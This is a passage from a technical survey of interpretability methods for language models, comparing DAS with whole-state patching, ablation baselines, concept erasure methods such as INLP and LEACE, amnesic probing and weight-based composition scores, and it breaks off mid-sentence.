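*CausalGym* reported whole-state patching as a baseline alongside the methods it ranked. When Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the published scores by that baseline, the median for DAS was between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size. DAS exceeded the baseline in 251 of 261 entries, while the other six methods did so in 112 of 1,740. This pattern is expected if DAS's lead depends on its training objective, since DAS is the only one of these methods whose training rewards a larger effect.

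They also found that the released code passes the token positions of the base and source sentences in the wrong order, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. When they corrected the order and re-ran five models, the difference of means rose from 0.58–0.78 of the baseline to 0.96–0.98 on those tasks. DAS stayed at 1.9–3.7 times the baseline. The error made simpler methods look worse, but it did not cause DAS to exceed the whole state.

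*CausalGym*'s selectivity score, which adjusts for the control tasks, removes most of DAS's lead over whole-state patching. By that score, DAS did better on the median task in only the two smallest of the nine models.

The comparison is consistent with some published conclusions. One *CausalGym* task uses sentences beginning "No farmer that", which can continue with "any", and sentences beginning "The farmer that", which need "some". *CausalGym* describes the information about negation moving from early words to "that", then to the auxiliary verb and finally to the main verb. Whole-state patching in Pythia-1b shows the same path. But DAS also finds a strong effect at the first word, many layers after the information has moved to later words. From layer 6 to layer 8, the DAS effect there is 1.1 to 1.4 times $T$, while copying the whole state gives at most $0.06\,T$. Holding attention fixed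 removes at least 97% of the DAS effect. A reader who had only the DAS map could conclude that the model still depends on "No" in those layers.

A second published result is less clear. Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction for sentiment scored 109.8% in Pythia-1.4b. Their code patches the direction at every position of a layer, where whole-state patching scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the code with three random starts and got 114.7%, with an uncertainty band from 85.0% to 137.4%. With so few test prompts (22 to 28 per model), the published score is consistent with no excess over 100%. Of the seven models they tried, only Pythia-410m scored far above 100%, at 198.8%, and even that band included 100% once they widened it to allow for the small sample. The direction was also trained only at the adjective, so the training objective did not reward its effect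 across the whole layer.

Benchmarks that count correct answers, such as *RAVEL* and most of MIB, show only part of this. A direction that pushes three times as far as the whole state gets the same score if the whole state already changes the answer on every pair, but if the whole state fails on some pairs, the extra push can turn those failures into successes. At the readout, whole-state patching has exactly the model's own accuracy on the source inputs, and DAS was significantly more accurate in 555 of the 1,103 cases where its effect exceeded $T$. The extra push might also explain why IIA exceeded the model's accuracy in the Alpaca study, although Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test that model. Methods that outperform DAS on MIB could likewise score higher because they push further, which is another reason to be cautious about them.

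### A check on the size of an effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect $e$:

1. Measure $G^*$ at the same site, with a confidence interval. At the readout, or when copying every position of a layer, it equals $T$.
2. Report the ratio $e/G^*$. If it is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
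3. If $e$ is above zero but $G^*$ is not, don't take $e$ as evidence that the model uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the swap with attention held fixed in every case. The whole procedure takes at most five patched runs per pair and needs no training beyond what produced the direction. The table shows the results for the movie review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with effects as multiples of $T$.

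| Site | DAS effect $e$ | $G^*$ | $e/G^*$ | $e$ with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | none | 0.006 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

At "sweet", DAS has about the same effect as the whole state. At "cherished" and "I", nearly all of its effect depends on changed attention. At the readout there is no later attention to change, and the excess comes entirely from the angle between the gradient and the change in the state.

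The check measures the size of an effect, so it doesn't establish whether the direction is the one that carries the concept. In the three-unit network, for example, $v$ and unit 3 both have a ratio of exactly 1. In GPT-2 small, the check flags the MLP direction, because the whole layer had no positive effect, but it also finds an excess for $v_{\text{resid}}$. This excess only means that the large effect of $v_{\text{resid}}$ isn't an additional reason to trust that direction. The other evidence that Makelov and colleagues gave for it still stands.

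### LoReFT and edits without a source input

LoReFT's loss also rewards behaviour, so it might have the same problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz did not measure LoReFT, and all their experiments use swaps between two inputs. They mention the ReFT family only as an example of interventions that are trained to produce an output and can therefore create that output.

The first-order argument does suggest that LoReFT has more freedom than DAS. The effect of a DAS swap, $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$, is zero if the state doesn't vary along $d$, and the swap can't move the state further than $\Delta$ does. LoReFT adds $R^\top u$, where $u = Wh + b - Rh$, and changes the log odds by about $(Rw) \cdot u$. Because $u$ depends on the trained parameters $W$ and $b$, the state doesn't have to vary within the subspace on ordinary inputs, and no difference between natural states limits the length of the edit. An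 edit of a given length raises the log odds most when it points along $w$, whether or not earlier components write in that direction.

For the same reason, neither the range of $M$ nor the angle formula applies to LoReFT, and there is no source state to copy as a reference. One could still test the subspace separately from the edit by keeping the trained $R$, discarding $W$ and $b$, and swapping the model's own values through $R$ between inputs with different answers. The effect could then be compared with that of whole-state patching at the same site. If the swap did almost nothing where whole-state patching had a clear effect, LoReFT's success would depend on values that the model doesn't produce in that subspace by itself. A ratio near 1 between the two effects would be encouraging, but it would not resolve the question that this check always leaves open.

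Work on steering vectors gives some idea of how far a learned edit can push a frozen model. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), Subramani, Suresh and Peters trained a separate vector for each sentence by maximising

$$\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z_{\text{steer}})$$

where $x_t$ is the sentence's $t$-th token and $z_{\text{steer}}$ is the vector added to the hidden state. The model was GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Subramani (2026), in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, reviews this work and reports that the model reproduced nearly all of the 256 test sentences exactly, even when the vector was present only at the first time step of a middle layer.

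Those were natural sentences, which GPT-2 could in principle have produced anyway. Earlier experiments from 2019, which Subramani also reviews, used LSTMs, an older kind of language model, and added the vector at every step. They included sequences of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 20,000. In the largest model, a trained vector could make the frozen network emit up to 28 random tokens almost perfectly. Specifying such a sequence takes about 400 bits, and since the tokens are random, that information has to come from the vector rather than from what the network learned about language.

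The network still mattered, because natural sentences were much easier to recover than random sequences of similar length. Each steering vector had to produce only one sequence, much as each factual-recall direction in GPT-2 XL had to handle only one pair of facts. Fitting a LoReFT edit is harder because one set of parameters has to work for a whole dataset, which leaves less room for memorising individual outputs. However, $W$ lets the edit vary with the input, unlike a fixed steering vector.

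## Ablation experiments: does the model need the subspace?

An ablation removes the value in a subspace and measures how much worse the model does without it, whereas a swap replaces that value with another of the model's own values. In a linear network the two experiments give the same number, so ablation can add information only because real models are non-linear. The result of an ablation depends on what the experimenter puts in the value's place and, when the claim is about a concept such as subject number, on which subspace the experimenter ablates.

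### The choice of baseline

In the ablation $\tilde h = h - PP^\top(h - a)$, the baseline $a$ can be zero, the average hidden state or the state on another input drawn at random. Researchers call these zero, mean and resample ablation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose optimal ablation, which searches for the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(f(x;\, h \leftarrow \tilde h),\; f(x)\big)$$

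Here $L$ measures how far the ablated output is from the unedited one.

For example, suppose the coordinate $c = p^\top h$ is 2 after singular subjects and 6 after plural ones, with equally many of each. One later component outputs $c$, and another outputs $\lvert c - 4 \rvert$, which two neurons can compute. The second output is 2 for both singular and plural subjects, so it carries no information about number. The table gives the average squared change in each output.

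| Ablation | Replacement for $c$ | Error when the output is $c$ | Error when the output is $\lvert c-4 \rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Mean | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Resample | 2 or 6 at random | 8 | 0 |
| Optimal | best constant for each output | 4 | 0 |

Mean-ablating either component produces the same error, although only the first passes on the subject's grammatical number. Ablating the second causes an error because it introduces the value 4, which no sentence produces. Resample ablation gives the correct result for the second component but doubles the error for the first, because half the time it supplies the opposite grammatical number, whereas mean ablation supplies none.

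Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the input, from spoofing, the insertion of wrong information. Spoofing can make the model treat one input as another or push it into a state that never occurred in training. Only the effects of deletion are relevant to whether the model needs the information.

Optimal ablation never gives a larger error than zero, mean or resampling ablation. Zero and the mean are among the constants it can choose, and the error under resampling is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the error under the best constant. Any error above the optimal error is therefore due to spoofing. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, spoofing accounted for most of the error under the other three methods. For the median attention head or MLP, the optimal error was 11.1% of the error under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling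 and 33.0% of that under mean ablation.

Optimal ablation requires some training. Mueller and colleagues start from the mean and run up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent for each component. The result also depends on the mix of inputs. If nine in ten subjects are singular, the constant for "singular" still produces the correct verb form nine times in ten, so grammatical number looks almost unnecessary.

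### Erasing a concept

These recipes start from a given subspace. To find out whether a model needs subject number at all, the experimenter has to remove all the information about it that later layers could use. Most methods remove only the information that a linear classifier could find.

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its direction. Lasri and colleagues used INLP to collect several number directions. With more than two labels, each round removes about one direction per label.

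A state with two coordinates shows why one round may not be enough. Let $h = (s + t,\; t)$, where $s$ is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and $t$ is 1 for the past tense and −1 for the present, with all four combinations equally common. The best linear probe for number subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so INLP removes the direction $(1, -1)$. That leaves $(t + s/2,\; t + s/2)$, and a new probe can still predict number correctly for three of the four combinations. INLP then removes $(1, 1)$, which leaves nothing of the state, so the model loses tense along with number.

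Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) avoids this by starting from a theorem, proved in *LEACE* (2023), that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average hidden state. The proof that equal averages are sufficient is short. A linear classifier's average output over a class equals its output at the class's average state, so if those states are equal, its average output is the same for every class. Under a convex loss such as cross-entropy, always guessing that average output gives an expected loss no higher than the classifier's.

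For a two-valued concept, it is enough to remove the difference $\delta$ between the two class means. In this case the LEACE formula reduces to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

where $\mu$ is the average state and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the states. The edit moves $h$ only along $\delta$, but it calculates how far by reading the state along a different vector, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. In the example, $\delta$ points along $(1, 0)$ and $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ along $(1, -1)$, which responds to number and not to tense. The result is $(t, t)$, so LEACE has removed $s$ and left everything else. A simpler method, mean projection, removes the component along $\delta$ itself. It gives $(0, t)$, which deletes the first coordinate's copy of the tense as well.

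With more labels, LEACE first rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, then projects out the directions that vary with the labels and undoes the rescaling. In BERT, with 18 part-of-speech tags, this removes 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP remove 360 dimensions, but a classifier still does better than guessing the most common tag. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports a similar result for gender in word vectors, where one mean projection did about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

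Classes with equal averages can still be told apart. If a coordinate were 0 for singular subjects and −3 or 3 equally often for plural ones, the averages would match, but two neurons could recover number from the absolute value. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even a linear score can remain informative, as measured by how well it ranks examples, because a few extreme cases can balance the averages.

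### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test whether a model uses a property. They removed linguistic properties from BERT's final hidden states with INLP, then measured how often the output layer predicted the right word from what remained. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The unedited model got 94% of the words right because they were visible in the input.

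| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named-entity label | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

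Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but removing that information from the hidden states slightly improved the model's predictions. Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy poorly predicts a property's importance, and reported a rank correlation of only about 0.09 between the two. That correlation is based on six properties, which are too few for a good estimate, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence. Even that result shows only that the output layer doesn't need the information. Earlier layers may have already used it, as the paper suggests.

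The random control was an advance, but it also exposes a weakness in the first row. Removing any 738 of the state's 768 dimensions leaves almost nothing of it. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words, INLP removed 820 directions for dependency labels, which is more than the state's 768 dimensions, and the random control performed exactly as badly.

A second control supplied the erased label as an extra input and retrained the output layer. For coarse part of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, which suggests that the missing label explained the loss. But this is higher than the unedited model's accuracy, so the explicit label must add information of its own, and accuracy could recover even if the missing label did not fully explain the loss. For dependency labels, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%.

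Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments. With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three. With LEACE and mean projection, which are more precise, removing the property lowered the model's accuracy in all three experiments and removing random directions had little effect, but the drops were much smaller than with INLP. Erasing fine part of speech with LEACE lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points, compared with 82 in the original study. For dependency labels, the drop was 7 points with LEACE and 15 with mean projection, compared with 87 originally. Newly trained probes did equally badly on dependency labels after either method, so the larger drop with mean projection is probably due to other information it removes.

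The erasure method can also change the layer where a concept seems to matter most. *LEACE* erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time and found the largest effect in layer 11, whereas INLP had its largest effect in layer 6.

### A fresh probe after the ablation

As a shortcut, many studies train one probe, remove its direction from the running model, and treat a large drop in performance as evidence that the model needs the information and a small drop as evidence that it doesn't. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained a new probe on the ablated states to check whether the information was gone.

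Jiang trained 60 small networks, four for each combination of five architectures and three tasks. The architectures were transformers, two versions of Mamba (a recurrent alternative to the transformer), LSTMs and the similar GRUs, all with four layers and 128 dimensions. In the Parity task, the network outputs after every symbol whether the number of ones so far is odd. In $S_3$, it tracks the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of three objects. In Dyck, it outputs how deeply the brackets are nested.

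In 58 of the 60, removing one direction left a fresh probe's accuracy within 0.02 of its value before the removal. On Dyck, the networks lost close to a third of their accuracy after the removal, even though the target was still fully readable. On Parity and $S_3$, they lost between 0 and 4.9%.

Jiang explains both patterns with a state that stores a two-valued target $y$ twice, $h = (y, y)$. If the probe reads the first coordinate, removing that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$. The model then fails if later layers also read the first coordinate, but is unaffected if they read the second. In both cases a new probe can still recover $y$ from the state, so neither result shows whether the model needs $y$.

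The LEACE theorem makes this less surprising. The direction to remove is the difference between the class means, and a probe's weights usually point in a different direction, as they did in the tense example. For a two-valued target like Parity, removing the right direction would have been enough to stop every linear probe from recovering the target. The objection therefore applies to removing a probe's direction without checking the result, and checking requires only one more probe.

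Jiang instead kept running INLP until a fresh probe was at chance or INLP had removed 100 directions. The table gives some of the results. The drop is the accuracy lost as a share of the accuracy above chance.

| Task and network | Directions removed | Accuracy of a fresh probe (chance) | Drop | Drop for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 0.66 (0.50) | 0.95 | 0.00 |
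| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 (0.50) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| $S_3$, LSTM | 100 | 0.56 (0.17) | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Dyck, transformer | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.93 | 0.59 |

In nine of the ten combinations for Parity and $S_3$, ablating the subspace caused an average drop of between 0.78 and 0.98, while ablating random subspaces of the same size caused a drop of at most 0.039. Jiang concludes that most of the model's performance on these tasks depends on representations that had looked inert.

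This is weaker evidence that the model needs the subspace than it appears. For Parity and $S_3$, the first layer where a probe could read the target was nearly always the last of the four. The target is also the label the network has to output, and an output layer is a linear classifier, usually applied after a normalisation step. Removing everything a linear classifier could use at that point will almost certainly destroy the output. Removing random directions does so little harm there, even when they take up most of the space, probably because the remaining dimensions hold a weaker copy of the answer that is still strong enough for the correct label to score highest.

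The Dyck results come from earlier layers, so they are more informative about what later computation depends on. Removing any 100 of 128 dimensions is destructive, so Jiang also compares the networks with 32 removed. The transformer then lost 0.83, against 0.04 when random directions were removed, and the two Mamba versions lost 0.56 and 0.67, against at most 0.03. LSTMs and GRUs lost 0.28 and 0.14 even when the removed directions were random.

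The low average for Mamba on Parity includes one run in which INLP needed to remove only 23 directions. A fresh probe then scored 0.514, close to chance, yet the network lost no accuracy. So a target can be unreadable to linear probes while the network still uses it. Jiang points out that a quantity can survive in non-linear form, and draws no conclusion about Mamba because the four runs vary so much.

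Little computation remained after this last layer to recover such a code, but normalisation might have been enough. Suppose that after erasure one coordinate is always 1, and another is 0 for even strings and −3 or 3 for odd ones. The class averages match, so logistic regression stays at chance. Dividing the state by its length leaves the first coordinate at 1 for even strings and lowers it to 0.32 for odd ones, which a linear output layer can separate. The probe might also have missed a weak linear signal. In either case, a zero drop after erasure shows only that the network can do without those 23 directions, not that it can do without the parity of the string.

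In fine-tuned language models with 768 dimensions, erasing even 256 directions brought only 4 of 16 runs to chance. On Parity, this partial erasure still lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 in Pythia-160M and 0.89 in Mamba-130M, while erasing random subspaces lowered it by less than 0.03. These layers were also at or near the end of the models.

### When a used subspace looks unnecessary

The state $(y, y)$ stores $y$ twice within one hidden state. Models can also store the same information at other token positions, or compensate after the ablation. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of factual recall, removing one attention layer increased another's effect on the answer.

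*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured such compensation for single attention heads in Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of its training text. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the right word's logit without passing through later components. If resample ablation reduces a head's direct effect from 2 to 0 but the logit falls by only 0.5, later components have made up the other 1.5. For many heads in the later layers, the components after them partly made up for the ablation on the 2% of tokens where the head had its largest direct effect, leaving a small but noticeable drop in the logit.

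These studies removed heads and layers, and *The Hydra Effect* leaves open whether later components also compensate when features are removed. If they do, the drop after a subspace ablation understates how much the unedited model relied on the subspace. To exclude compensation, one can hold later components at their unedited outputs and measure only the direct effect, but this also excludes any use those components make of the subspace.

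An ablation can also have little effect because the removed direction carries little of the state's variance. Researchers often rescale every coordinate to the same variance before training a probe. Converting the probe's weights back to the original coordinates increases the weights on those that barely vary. Jiang found that the probe's direction for Parity in the pretrained Mamba carried no more variance than a random direction, so the 0.02% drop after removing it doesn't show whether the model uses that direction.

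*LEACE* erases a concept at every layer to stop later layers from restoring it, a procedure called concept scrubbing. Each erasure changes the states that later layers compute, so the procedure goes through the layers in order, fitting and applying LEACE at each one using states computed from the already scrubbed layers. Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA-7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69.

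### When an unused subspace looks necessary

For Pythia-12B, scrubbing raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, which is worse than the 2.66 bits from a predictor that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could in principle still use word frequencies, so some of the damage must have another source. The random control did not reveal this damage. Its loss was only 0.63 because random directions contain little of anything the model uses, whereas the directions that separate nouns from verbs probably carry much other information.

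A better control matches the subspace in more than size. Jiang also removed random directions along which the states varied about as much as along the probe's direction, within 20%. The relative drop never exceeded 0.004, so the amount of variance removed does not explain the damage from removing the probe's directions. That damage could still come from other information in the same directions.

One can look for such shared information by removing the part that supposedly serves a different task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* did this in five language models with circuits, sets of attention heads and MLPs that seem responsible for a task. Removing a task's circuit usually hurt performance on that task more than removing a random set of the same size and composition. But with one of the two methods for finding circuits, removing another task's circuit hurt almost as much, with an average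 difference of 0.7 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for the other method. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs, which were necessary for the other tasks too.

Even a clean result leaves open what the subspace represents. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 in two artificial languages with no tokens in common. For each language, they found the eight dimensions along which the states for different answers varied most. They then removed one language's subspace while testing the other, and kept the average state unchanged. Accuracy fell by 0.989 at the end of the model and by 0.928 before the MLP. Removing the corresponding subspace from a separately trained model cost only 0.001. (That subspace overlapped with the model's own no more than a random one would, so this control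 adds little to a random subspace.)

The model needs the same eight dimensions for both languages, but within them it represents the same number differently in each language. The states for the same number in the two languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.015, and the output layer for one language correctly decoded answers computed in the other only 1.1% of the time, about chance.

### Better answers in the wrong language

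Removing a subspace sometimes improves a model. Zhao and colleagues hypothesized that language-specific variation interferes with a shared process of reasoning, so they suppressed directions associated with language in a model's middle layers and amplified them near the output. They reported gains in multilingual mathematics. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tested what such edits remove and why accuracy rises.

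They estimated language subspaces in two ways, from the average state for each of eleven languages and from the differences between translations of the same problem. After they removed a subspace completely, a probe trained on the original states often failed. In Qwen2.5-7B, its accuracy fell from 100% to 36% when they removed ten dimensions based on the averages. New probes trained on the states after removal stayed above 99.7% accuracy in every model and setting they tried. Removing ten high-variance directions, found without language labels, lowered the original probe's accuracy about as much. So the subspaces did not contain all the information about language, and they were not clearly different from the directions in which the states vary most.

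Punglia and colleagues then tried 37 versions of the edit on Qwen2.5-7B, applying each only while the model read the prompt. They counted how many answers were correct, how many were in the language of the problem, and how many were both.

| Edit | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Ten dimensions, highest accuracy | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
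| One dimension, most answers meeting both conditions | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The most accurate version answered about a fifth of the problems in the wrong language. It gave more correct answers, but fewer that did what the task asked. The one-dimensional edit looks better, but Punglia and colleagues chose it from the 37 using the same problems they scored it on, so its 1.6-point advantage needs confirmation.

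Changing only the prompt produced a similar gain without editing any hidden state. When the worked examples and answer cue were in Chinese and the problem stayed in its own language, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 3.4 points, while the share of answers in the right language fell by 95 points. English versions raised accuracy by 1.8 points. A change of output language is therefore enough to explain a gain of this size, without supposing that the edit removed interference from the model's reasoning. The length limit may also have contributed. Without an edit, 79% of the Telugu responses reached the 512-token limit, and an answer in English or Chinese usually needs fewer tokens.

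The comparison does not establish how the edit works, and Punglia and colleagues don't claim that it explains the gains of Zhao and colleagues, who used a different procedure and reported no drop in answers in the right language. Accuracy can also improve without the model answering in another language. When Punglia and colleagues gave a different model, GLM-Z1, English examples and explicitly asked it to answer in the language of the problem, its accuracy rose from 70.8% to 74.6% and the share of its answers in the right language rose from 94.5% to 97.0%.

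## Computing from the weights which components read and write a subspace

Swaps and ablations measure how the output responds to changes in a subspace, but they don't identify which components write information into it or read information from it. The weights can narrow down the candidates without running the model, because every component reads from and writes to the residual stream through fixed matrices. However, the weights show only which connections are possible, not which ones carry information on ordinary text.

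### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score to measure how well the output of one attention head matches the input of a later one. Apart from the attention weights, which decide how much a head takes from each position, the matrix $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ determines what the head adds to the stream. A later head can pick up that addition in three ways. Up to a constant factor, its attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

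$$h_i^\top W_{QK}\, h_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

so the addition can change the score through either $h_i$ or $h_j$, or it can change the content that the later head carries over.

| Channel | What the earlier head's output changes | Reading matrix $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Query | where this position attends | $W_{QK}^\top$ |
| Key | how much other positions attend to this one | $W_{QK}$ |
| Value | what the later head carries over from here | $W_{OV}$ of the later head |

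With $W$ for the earlier head's $W_{OV}$, the score is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

The reading matrix for keys is $W_{QK}$, not $W_K$ alone. A head could have large key weights for subject number, but number could not affect its attention if no query matched them. $W_{QK}$ gives such key weights no weight, whereas $W_K$ would count them in full. An earlier head can also write at both positions, changing the query and the key together, but Wang proves that the score for this combined route never exceeds the score for either side alone, so it needs no separate channel.

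Wang applies the same formula to every kind of component and calls it the coupling coefficient, $C$. For two neurons, $C$ is the absolute cosine similarity between the earlier neuron's writing vector and the later neuron's reading vector. The unembedding, the matrix that turns the final state into logits, counts as a component that reads.

To see what $C$ measures, it helps to take the matrices apart. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into perpendicular input directions, each paired with an output direction and multiplied by a gain. Let $p_i$ be the share of $R$'s total squared gain that belongs to its $i$-th input direction, $q_j$ the same share for $W$'s $j$-th output direction, and $\theta_{ij}$ the angle between the two. Then

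$$C^2 = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, q_j \cos^2\theta_{ij}$$

So $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines. It is high when the directions the writer uses most are also the ones the reader amplifies most.

The squared cosines between any direction and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so for a random direction each averages $1/d$. The chance level of $C^2$, meaning its expected value when one component's weights are rotated at random, is therefore exactly $1/d$, whatever the gains. $C^2$ measures selective alignment rather than how much information can pass. If reader and writer both use all $d$ directions equally, $C^2$ is also $1/d$, even though the reader receives everything the writer sends.

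### Read and written shares of a subspace

For a subspace $P$ with $k$ dimensions, the corresponding quantities are

$$\text{read share} = \frac{\lVert RP \rVert_F^2}{\lVert R \rVert_F^2}, \qquad \text{written share} = \frac{\lVert P^\top W \rVert_F^2}{\lVert W \rVert_F^2}$$

The read share is the fraction of a component's squared reading weight that falls inside the subspace, and the written share is the same fraction for its writing weight. Both average $k/d$ for a random subspace. Wang uses this formula for single directions. Summing it over the $k$ perpendicular columns of $P$ applies the published score directly, but the summed version has not been separately validated.

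Components count as readers if they come after the site, which depends partly on the order of computation within a layer. In GPT-2, each MLP reads the output of the attention heads in its own layer, but in Pythia the heads and MLP of a layer run in parallel, so the MLP cannot read what those heads write.

Take a four-dimensional subspace in GPT-2 small. With $d = 768$, the chance level is $4/768$, or 0.52%. Whether a read share of 1.5% is remarkable then depends on how the reader distributes its gain. For a subspace, Wang's exact variance under random rotation becomes

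$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{2k(1 - k/d)}{(d-1)(d+2)} \Big( \sum_i p_i^2 - \frac{1}{d} \Big)$$

The table applies it to three hypothetical readers.

| Reader | Standard deviation by chance | Largest possible share | Standard deviations above chance at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, gain spread evenly over 64 directions | 0.04% | 6.25% | 22 |
| Head, half of its squared gain on one direction | 0.18% | 52% | 5.3 |
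| Single neuron | 0.37% | 100% | 2.7 |

The even head would reach 1.6% if one of the subspace's four directions lay wholly within the span of the head's 64 input directions and the other three were orthogonal to that span. For the neuron, 1.5% is much weaker evidence than 2.7 standard deviations would normally be. The chance distribution has a long upper tail, so about one random subspace in 48 does as well. Wang avoids this problem by counting how many neurons exceed a threshold and comparing the count with the exact chance distribution.

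### Testing hundreds of components at once

Suppose the site is the input to layer 6 of GPT-2 small. The 72 heads in the remaining six layers have three channels each, which makes 216 tests. At the usual 5% level, about 11 of them would look significant even if the subspace were random.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Wang uses for pairs of heads, limits the expected proportion of false positives among the accepted results. One sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank $j$ at which

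$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{j}{m}\, q$$

and accepts every result up to that rank. With $m = 216$ and $q = 0.05$, a single result has to reach 0.00023 to be accepted alone, but ten results pass together if the tenth is below 0.0023.

The same six layers contain 18,432 neurons. The probability that a random subspace with $k = 4$ contains more than a share $s$ of a neuron's reading vector is $(1 + 382s)(1 - s)^{382}$. By chance, we expect about 71 neurons to exceed 2% and 0.05 to exceed 4%.

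These calculations use random rotations as the chance baseline, which suits an untrained network. Training aligns components in general, and 47% of head pairs in GPT-2 small lie at least two standard deviations above that baseline. To find the exceptional pairs, Wang compares each one with other pairs of the same type and the same number of layers apart, using the group's median and median absolute deviation. If the mean and standard deviation are used instead, the strongest connections inflate the estimated spread by up to a factor of five, and 61% of the selected connections no longer qualify. The method assumes that real connections are rare within a group. That assumption fails for the token embedding, which nearly every head reads, so Wang reports only the size of the effect in that case.

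Random subspaces are also a weak baseline for a learned subspace, because DAS and LoReFT favour directions that later components respond to. Subspaces trained the same way on a control task would be a better baseline. If their read shares are equally high, the shares reflect the training objective rather than the concept.

### Normalisation, rotary encoding and gates

Before each reading, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the state's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(h)$, multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. With the factors collected in $\gamma$ and the constants in $\beta$, a component receives

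$$R\,\mathrm{LN}(h) = \frac{1}{\sigma(h)}\, R\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\Big(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big) h + R\beta$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. Everything between $1/\sigma(h)$ and $h$ is a fixed matrix, and this matrix should replace $R$ in the read share. Otherwise a component might seem to read a direction that $\gamma$ has almost switched off. No component can read the direction in which all entries are equal, because subtracting the mean removes it. Wang therefore removes it from the writing matrices too, so that their norms don't include output that nothing can receive. (Models with RMS normalisation skip the subtraction.)

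The division by $\sigma(h)$ varies with the input, so it can't be folded into the weights. It scales all directions at a position equally, which leaves the read share unchanged, but it makes the subspace coordinates that later components receive depend on the rest of the state. If activity outside the subspace doubles $\sigma(h)$, those coordinates are halved. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) examines how such changes can make a head attend to the wrong token. In models trained to do addition, artificially changing the norms by up to about 10% caused this error 1% of the time.

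Position needs separate treatment in the many models that encode it by rotating queries and keys. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write the matrix for a query and a key that are $\tau$ positions apart as

$$W_{QK}^{(\tau)} = W_Q^\top\, \Omega_\tau\, W_K$$

where $\Omega_\tau$ is the rotation. The read shares for queries and keys can therefore change with distance. In the four-layer model that they study, one pair of query and key weights interacts strongly for tokens a short way back, and weakly or even negatively for tokens further back. It makes sense to calculate the shares at several distances. Wang's $W_{QK}$ contains no rotation, so for the Pythia models, which use rotary encoding, the query and key scores strictly describe only $\tau = 0$, a token attending to itself. Rotation can't make a head read a direction that $W_K$ sends to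 zero, though, and it doesn't affect the value channel.

Gated MLPs, which many recent models use, give each neuron two reading vectors. The neuron writes

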